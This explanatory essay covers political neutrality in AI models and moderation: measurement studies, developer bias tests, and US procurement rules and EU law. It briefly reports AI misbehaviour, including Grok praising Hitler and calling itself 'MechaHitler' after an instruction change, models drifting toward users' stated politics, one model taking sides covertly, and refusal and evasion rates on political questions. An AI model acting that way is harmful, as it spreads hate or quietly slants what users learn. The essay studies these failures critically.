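A second reader helps only if they can change the outcome. McDonald spotted some of the bad explanations without knowing where they came from, but DOGE overruled him. A rule requiring agencies to buy politically neutral models would not have prevented the cancellations either, because the slant came from the officials' question and purpose.

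More accurate labels would not have made the cancellations lawful either. McMahon held that it didn't matter whether a project really concerned DEI, because the government had ended the grant for the viewpoint it believed the project expressed. A better classifier would not have flagged the whaling museum, but it would still have flagged the documentary about Jewish women's slave labour.

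## Why neutrality matters and whether a model can have it

The officials who cancelled the humanities grants had a political aim before they opened ChatGPT. A platform or ministry with no such aim can still favour one side if its software is biased and nobody notices. How much this matters depends partly on how the software compares with the people it replaces.

### The case for objectivity

Suppose half of a platform's human reviewers wrongly remove 6% of side A's permitted posts and 2% of side B's, while the other half wrongly remove 2% of A's and 6% of B's. If posts are assigned to reviewers at random, each side loses 4% of its permitted posts. If a single model with the first group's error rates reviews every post instead, A loses 6% and B loses 2%. With a million permitted posts from each side, A would lose 60,000 and B 20,000, instead of about 40,000 each.

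If n reviewers judge independently and share the work equally, their combined lean is the lean they have in common plus a random part of about s/√n, where s measures how much individual reviewers differ. With 400 reviewers and an s of 4 percentage points, the random part is 0.2 points. If a platform replaces them with one model, n is 1 no matter how many posts the model reads, so the random part no longer averages out.

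A slant like this is hard to see from any single case. Someone whose post is removed doesn't know that an opponent's similar post stayed up. In the experiment with imaginary city budgets, slanted models seemed to influence people who noticed the slant as much as those who didn't. Requiring accuracy isn't enough to prevent slant, because a system can deceive people using only true facts, as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*.

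Governments have a further reason to care about neutrality, because people who dislike a chatbot's politics can switch to another chatbot but can't switch to another benefits agency. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who described one meaning of neutrality as the state doing nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", or overall view of what is right and good, over another.

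One reply is that human reviewers are biased too. Their errors cancel out only if they share little political bias, and in the study by Sap and colleagues, raters' politics affected which posts they found racist. Even if the errors do cancel out overall, whether a user's post stays up still depends on who reviews it. A model is more consistent, and an auditor can run 10,000 test posts through it, correct it and run them again. The scale that makes a model's slant harmful also makes the slant easier to find and fix, so the argument from scale is a better reason to test models than to keep human reviewers.

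Another reply is that equal treatment needn't produce equal results. A rule against false voting dates will fall harder on whichever side posts more of them, and relaxing it to even out the totals would reward that side. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that if the quality of information differs between political camps, a model may have to include misinformation to treat them alike.

They also note that private companies have free speech rights and that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. Those are good reasons to let a company sell a chatbot with a declared point of view, but they don't justify a slanted tool in a ministry, because the people a ministry serves never chose the tool.

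### Four meanings of neutrality

People who call for a neutral model can mean at least four things. The table applies each meaning to a contested question (whether the United States should keep the death penalty) and a factual one (whether human activity is causing climate change). Suppose 55% of the public want to keep the death penalty and 70% accept that people are causing climate change.

| Meaning of neutrality | Death penalty | Climate change |
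|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take sides | The model declines to answer | The model withholds a settled fact |
| Presenting both sides | The model gives the case for keeping it and for abolishing it | The model sets a discredited view beside the scientific one |
| Matching public opinion | 55 answers in 100 favour keeping it | 30 answers in 100 are false |
| Even-handedness | Supporters and opponents who ask for an essay get equally good ones | A user who wants the false claim defended gets as good an essay as one who wants the true claim defended |

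On the death penalty, all four approaches to neutrality are defensible, but they produce different text. Matching public opinion also requires someone to choose which public to match, since Texans and Swedes would set different targets. Even-handedness gives no guidance when a user asks an open question without taking a side.

On climate change, all four fail unless someone first exempts settled facts. Anthropic makes this exemption for its Claude models. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but should be factually accurate on every topic. The dispute then shifts to what counts as a consensus, and political camps often disagree about that.

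Stray proposes that, on a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. If 80% of the left and 50% of the right approve of one draft, and 60% of each approve of another, this standard favours the second, although the first has the higher average. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, so the standard is less demanding than it sounds. But if one side rejects a well-established fact, a clear statement of that fact may never get equal approval, while a vague one might.

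Not every meaning of neutrality suits every task. A moderation system has to keep a post or act on it, so it can't decline to decide or present both sides. It can be even-handed, applying the same standard to matching posts from each camp. A good AI summary of a public consultation would present both sides and report how many people held each view.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that a model can't be politically neutral. A moderate view between left and right is still a political position, and the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem, because inaction tends to favour the stronger side. They add that even if a model were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know the intentions behind it.

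They also give technical reasons. Training text and human ratings carry biases, sometimes unintended. And because models choose their words partly at random, even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a slanted answer.

These arguments differ in strength. The argument about silence applies well to government, where a briefing that leaves out a proposal usually helps the existing policy. The argument about confirmation shows that neutrality is hard to verify, not that it is impossible. The technical reasons describe how developers build models today, and random slants that go left as often as right would not amount to a political lean. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. It requires only that political principles not be justified by claiming that one idea of the good life is better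 than others.

Their practical conclusion is more useful than their claim that neutrality is impossible. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Technique | What happens | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines | Users may not learn their rights |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
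| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model gives all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as slanted | The slanted content remains |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets a similar answer | It rules out personal advice |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own politics | It can reinforce existing biases |
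| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leans | Informed users may still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leans | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved towards the user's declared politics, which fails uniform neutrality but satisfies reflective neutrality. Reflective neutrality also doesn't work for moderation, because a platform can't remove a post to please one reader and keep it up to please another.

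The formal definition of neutrality through diversity also has a gap, because it requires the models' answers to vary by more than a set amount but doesn't restrict where they are centred. Three models with scores of −9, −5 and −1 on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right) vary a great deal, but all are left of centre. The partisan ensemble that Feng and colleagues tested applies a similar idea within one moderation system, and someone still has to check that its models' political leanings balance.

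Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques four models used. GPT-4o came closest to the behaviour they wanted, giving several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions and answering 88.6% of voting questions directly. On questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Whether those responses were mistakes depends on whether universal rights count as settled. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of political opinion questions.

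The researchers chose the desired behaviour themselves, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. Human reviewers checked a small sample and agreed with 75% of GPT-4o's labels. All four models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the disagreement over what should count as settled.

### Does training for truth produce a lean?

If training a model to be truthful reliably moved it left, accuracy and political balance would conflict even on questions that seem unrelated to politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, which found a left lean in ordinary reward models, also examined this possibility. The researchers trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions,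 and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models.

Researchers had reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

The lean appeared even though the researchers had removed the political material they found in the truth datasets before training. That material, the most obvious explanation for the lean, made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others.

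Style could be another cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", a reward model might penalise both. The researchers tested this with a much simpler program that learns only from short runs of words. When trained on the machine-written facts, it showed a similar lean, so style may explain the reward models' lean on that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs.

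The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that left-leaning statements score higher because they are truer. Combining the regression coefficients gives a gap of about 0.07 in favour of the left on climate change, where scientific evidence bears directly on the dispute, and 0.23 on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about interests and values. Right-leaning statements scored higher by 0.15 on the death penalty and by 0.03 on taxation. A list of science facts can't establish whether a country should execute murderers, so the reward models must have learned something besides truth.

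Pretraining is a more plausible source. Pythia learned from The Pile, in which left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. The type of website may matter as well as the number of documents. Ceron and colleagues examined the 25 most common websites in Olmo 2's late pretraining set and found that established news outlets supplied 14% of left-leaning documents and 1% of right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 7% and 21%. A model that learned to associate truth with the tone of newspapers and encyclopaedias could favour the left even if its truth training contained no political examples. Nobody has tested this, and the available data on The Pile doesn't identify the websites.

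The test statements could also cause the lean. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair and may have worded the left-leaning statements more carefully. Training a reward model on the same datasets with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled would help identify the cause, because the labels would no longer carry information about truth. If the lean remained, it would have to come from the base model or the test statements.

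### How developers measure and train for neutrality

The easiest remedy is a standing instruction to be neutral. Westwood and his co-authors found that such an instruction made answers seem less slanted to people in both parties, and Andrew Hall suggested to Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could adjust their models according to how users perceive them. Perceived balance is only one target, and the largest developers have set their own.

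OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
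- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. OpenAI applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias.

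That last figure gives little information about political conversations, because most responses are about recipes, code and other unrelated topics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased under the same estimate. The main score also adds up faults in both directions, so a model's score could fall by 30% even if all the remaining faults favoured one party.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, measures even-handedness more directly. Fortune (2025) linked its timing to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican policy. A grader checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views.

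| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic tested Grok, Llama and its own models with their system prompts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may partly reflect that difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 35% of its answers, but this is an average over both sides, so a model that added caveats to 70% of conservative essays and no liberal ones would get the same figure.

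The test also can't detect a preference that appears only when the user doesn't ask for a particular side. Grok 4 scored 96%, although Americans had rated Grok's answers furthest to the left a few months earlier. Both results can be right, because a model can write equally good essays for each party on request and still lean one way when a user asks what the policy should be.

Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions and also rewards it in training for answers that fit a set of described traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to 23.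 Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny political stories and requests that the model try to persuade the user.

Anthropic also reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls that model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The scores without standing instructions matter most for moderation and government, because organisations that build their own tools on Claude don't have to adopt Anthropic's political guidelines and can configure it to reflect their own values.

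### When the developer is also the examiner

In both companies' main tests, a model graded answers from its own family. GPT-5 thinking graded the GPT-5 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself. A grader that finds one side's arguments more convincing may pass a pair of essays in which the other side's is weaker, which would benefit a model with the same lean. The companies also chose the questions and defined what counted as a fault. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complained that most of that model's system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

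Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Two rival models scored slightly above Claude, which is evidence against crude favouritism towards it. Agreement between the graders shows that they are consistent, but they could still share a political lean.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the pair because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as fair. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with a different grader.

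In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies' tests miss subtle differences in wording and legal reasoning. They wrote pairs of scenarios in which one country commits a possible crime under international law against another, with the countries' names swapped in the second version. A model might call the same act a "security operation" in one version and an "invasion" in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the differences between the two answers from 0 to 15, and none of the seven models it judged was a Claude model.

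Long answers always differ somewhat, so fictional countries and countries without a recent conflict served as a baseline. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the baseline countries, by between 0.50 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen 3.5 122B). Scores from a second judge from another company supported the same main conclusions, and hiding the country names from the judges changed the scores only slightly. The test compared countries, but the same design would suit moderation, with party names swapped in otherwise identical posts.

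### Changing the model's insides or its reading

Developers could also try to remove a political lean from the model itself. When Tam deleted the direction in Llama's activations that separated the two American parties, some sentences came out neutral but others stayed slanted. The method is promising for research but too inconsistent for a tool that makes decisions. Deleting a direction might also remove information the model needs, such as which party a post is mocking.

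Filtering training text for political balance is difficult. Olmo 2's late pretraining set went through stricter quality filters than the main one, yet its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was slightly higher. Those filters didn't target politics, but a developer who wanted to equalise the two sides in the main set would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the documents labelled left-leaning.

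Trying to remove all political text could make what remains more lopsided. The newer classifier used by Ceron and colleagues missed 19% of left-leaning web documents and 11% of right-leaning ones. If a collection held 40 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning documents per thousand, a filter with those error rates would leave 7.6 and 2.2, raising the ratio from 2 to about 3.5. The effect on the model might be smaller, because there would be far less political text. But a model trained on almost no political text would probably be bad at judging political posts.

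### Grok and its owner

Most developers say they want neutrality, but Elon Musk, according to Chalmers University of Technology, has said that Grok should be more in line with his own outlook.

In early July 2025, Musk announced an improved Grok, and xAI instructed the chatbot's public account on X not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed a change to the account's software that was live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

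The episode is a poor measure of Grok's ordinary political leanings, because praise of Hitler isn't a conservative position on issues such as taxes or immigration. But it does illustrate the argument from scale, because a few lines of instructions immediately changed the behaviour of a very public account and there was no second reviewer who could disagree.

Later measurements suggest that Musk has moved Grok only on some subjects. In the Swedish study, Grok stood to the right of its rivals on migration, crime and gender. But in the Washington Post's own test, reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), it gave left-leaning arguments slightly more often than right-leaning ones. Neither test compared Grok with an earlier version, so they don't measure how much Musk's wishes changed it. Gab's supposedly conservative Arya also leaned left in the Post's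 test, so an owner's stated aim doesn't reliably predict what a model writes.

xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions, which would let outsiders test part of the steering. They could give the same version of Grok its old and new instructions and compare the answers. Any change that xAI makes through training would remain hidden, because the training data and the ratings are secret.

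## Legal rules on political neutrality in AI and moderation

No US federal law requires xAI or any other company to make its chatbot politically neutral. The government can still choose which models it pays for, and in 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order applies to agencies, so it affects companies only through their federal contracts.

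### The order's two principles

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

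The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

The order cites three cases to justify these rules. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images it generated. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. A third produced the answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

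### What vendors must disclose

In Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to turn the principles into contract terms. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

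- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these has to include a measurement of political bias, so an agency could buy a model without seeing any such measurement. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, details of content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as those using matched political prompts. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

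Contracts should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps an agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, so a single biased answer would not normally end a contract. If the agency does end the contract over an uncorrected violation, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

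The memorandum covers any language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to apply it. For models obtained under a free open-source licence, agencies only need procedures for checking them before use. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

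### Does a lean from training data break the order?

Developers usually train models on web text because there is a lot of it. If left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, the model may lean left, but the developer did not "intentionally", in the ordinary sense of the word, encode that lean.

"Intentionally" can have a wider meaning. In American tort law, people can intend a result if they are substantially certain that their actions will cause it. A developer that has measured its base model's political lean knows roughly what to expect from training on similar text again. The order doesn't define "intentionally", but the narrower meaning fits it better because the order blames the altered historical images on training that prioritised DEI, which is a deliberate choice. If knowing about a lean were enough, a developer that measured its model's bias would be in a worse legal position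 than one that didn't.

Bias from post-training is harder to excuse, because developers deliberately choose the example answers and the instructions for raters, but their purpose may not be political. A company may reward certain answers to make its model harmless, and people disagree about whether that is also an ideological judgment.

The intent test can also favour developers who leave a model's inherited political lean alone, because they have encoded nothing on purpose. Adding right-leaning text to offset the lean is a deliberate political choice, and a developer who does so might have to convince an agency that aiming for the centre isn't partisan.

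The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" doesn't mention the developer's intent, so an agency could apply it to a political lean that a model picked up from its training data. But a model must also not "manipulate" its answers, and that word usually implies a purpose, so the text also supports applying the requirement only to deliberate bias.

The rule for developers can allow even a deliberate slant if it is disclosed. The order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor could perhaps sell a model with a disclosed instruction to favour free markets, although an agency might still reject it as not "neutral". Disclosure works less well for a lean inherited from training data, because no document will show it unless somebody has measured it.

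### The Energy Department's stricter clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a contract clause under which an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Intent is largely irrelevant under this clause, so a political lean from training data would violate it even if the developer did not intend it. Many of the chatbots in the audits described earlier would probably fail if the department applied the clause strictly.

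Read literally, the clause also protects false viewpoints, because a model that rejects the claim that vaccines cause autism disfavours a viewpoint. The clause separately requires factual and accurate output, so the department would presumably allow the correct answer, but the text doesn't specify which requirement takes priority.

Contractors must test for systematic bias, using matched prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. The choice of test matters because a model can handle matched requests evenly and still violate the clause with its default answers.

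If the department finds a material failure, it can give the contractor a deadline to correct it at no extra cost. After that, it can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or seek termination. The letter doesn't yet cover the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories.

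### How the General Services Administration changed its clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government use. It published the first draft of its AI acquisition policy, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March 2026 and a second draft in June. The final version took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it earlier (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

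| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Ideological neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI; no intentional partisan judgments | Same duties without the reference to DEI; lists ways of embedding judgments | Ban on partisan judgments removed |
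| Government's tests | Own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Own benchmarks, disclosed only if used to justify action against the contractor | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

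Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft was the strictest on neutrality. The draft also came closest to treating training data as a problem. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), contractors could not "intentionally introduce or embed" partisan judgments through methods such as "training data selection", fine-tuning or system prompts.

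The word "intentionally" still limited that ban. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning pages, and a writing-quality filter keeps 800 of the left-leaning pages and 700 of the right-leaning ones. The developer selected the data deliberately but did not intend to favour the left, so it probably would not have broken the ban, though it might have failed the separate duty to ensure that the model was neutral.

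The June draft softened the penalties. It added written notice and a chance to correct a failure before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The final clause focuses on factual accuracy, so a model that inherits a political lean from its training data no longer violates an express ban on partisan judgments. The contractor can still lose business, because the government can test the model for ideological content and suspend its use. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. On a $2 million order, the cap would limit the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to $500,000.

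The clause now covers less than the order, which still requires agencies to include terms on both principles. Agencies that buy through GSA may therefore need to add their own neutrality terms. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy it can use before formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon left more of the wording to its own buyers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy. Under the memo, compliance with the White House's rules is mandatory, and buyers get three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to require, one for requesting them from vendors and one for writing the duties into the contract. Buyers can adapt the language to the purpose and risk of each purchase, so two military offices could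 set different neutrality terms for the same model.

Pete Hegseth, the department's head, had earlier ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* replied that objectivity is hard to define for tasks such as judging an adversary's intentions or recommending targets. A left–right questionnaire would reveal little about a model's objectivity in either task.

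### Industry's objections

Many federal contractors sell or use models that other companies built. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality", because they have neither the technical access nor the bargaining power to change the model. It asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a model's provider refuses to cooperate.

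Palantir, which sells data software to the government, urged GSA to withdraw the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software trade group BSA called the neutrality provisions "infeasible", and NetChoice (2026), which represents internet companies, had objected to "vague definitions" in the March draft.

The argument about control is convincing for resellers but weaker for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can retrain their models and already publish political bias scores. In his memorandum, Vought recognises this difference and tells agencies to expect less information from companies further from the developer.

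The complaint about vagueness applies to developers too, because neither the order nor GSA's drafts specify which meaning of neutrality a model must satisfy. Secret benchmarks make it even harder for developers to know what is required. The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them without changing its other answers. But that doesn't justify hiding the definition of bias or the scoring rules.

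### Pressure towards the government's own views

Civil liberties groups fear that officials will call an answer biased because they dislike it. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other groups in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" neutrality requirements.

The order gives them grounds for concern. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official could use that language against a model that accurately summarises research on racial discrimination. The order names no comparable ideas from the right. The cancelled humanities grants also show how broadly officials can apply the label "DEI" when nobody defines it.

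The final GSA clause reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but objects to "unsolicited ideological content", which people could interpret very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though the shorter clause leaves less room for "political weaponization". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts as a sign of how "unworkable" the requirement was.

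The administration's main answer, given in the order, is that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but, as a buyer, has a duty not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That distinction is reasonable and justifies having a standard, but it doesn't answer the objection that officials could apply this one selectively. GSA's spokesperson told Will that the agency used the comments to clarify definitions and make the clause more workable. Publishing the test criteria and letting an independent body hear disputes would address the critics' concern more directly.

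### What US law allows governments to require of platforms

The government has much less power over how private platforms moderate content than over what it buys. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderated posts. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint.

In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that selecting and ordering posts in feeds such as Facebook's is expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. A state may not interfere with that expression to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". The court did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, which might include services such as direct messaging.

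The reasoning still makes a legal duty of political neutrality very hard to defend. Suppose a state required platforms to have the same rate of mistakenly removing permitted posts for Democrats and Republicans. That is a sensible measure of even-handedness, but a platform could argue that the state was overriding its editorial judgment. The First Amendment also lets a platform openly prefer one side.

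The court left open whether the First Amendment protects moderation decisions that a platform leaves to AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. It is unclear whether a person would then have made the expressive choice that the amendment protects. A platform has a stronger claim to protection if it writes detailed rules and uses a model to apply them than if it leaves the judgment to the model. A political lean inherited from training data would be closer to the model's judgment than to the platform's rules, because nobody at the company chose it.

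The Constitution also limits what the government can demand as a buyer. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring organisations that received federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled their speech outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify how the model it buys should behave, but would struggle to defend a demand that the company's public chatbot behave the same way. A company might still change both, since maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two.

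### The EU's rules for moderation

Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and to consider users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A platform can have strict rules against insults, but enforcing them against only one party's supporters would be hard to call objective. The law does not require equal numbers of removals from each side.

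Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for breaking the rules must generally tell the user which rule it applied, the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. This matters particularly for reduced visibility, which a user might otherwise never notice.

Users can challenge these decisions free of charge through the platform's complaint system, though small companies are mostly exempt from running one. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them by automated means alone. The original removal can still be fully automatic, so if a user never complains, a person may never review the case. A reviewer who nearly always accepts the model's output would also add little protection.

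Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these figures down by official EU language, but they don't have to break them down by political side.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could allow researchers to measure moderation error rates for each political side. Approved researchers can request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which include harm to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. These requests could cover removed posts, which outsiders otherwise can't see.

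### The EU's data duties for public-sector tools

The EU's AI Act regulates bias in training data mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

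Unlike the ban in Trump's order, these duties don't depend on intent, so a developer must look for harmful bias even if it got into the data by accident. Political bias can count, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. Article 10 requires the developer to consider how the bias could affect people when the system is in use, but it doesn't require equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents.

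The Act's high-risk uses in the public sector include deciding who qualifies for essential benefits, as well as some uses in policing, migration and the courts. A benefits tool that scored applicants lower because their letters mentioned a political group would clearly fall under this category. The Act also covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but not tools that only help campaigns organise their work.

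These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, these rules would probably not cover many of the policy tools discussed earlier. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include summarising public consultations, drafting policy options or ordinary content moderation. A tool that screened humanities grants would probably not count as high-risk either, because such grants are not essential public assistance. An EU ministry could therefore use a summarising tool that left out one side's arguments without breaching Article 10, although other laws on equal treatment and public decision-making would still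 apply.
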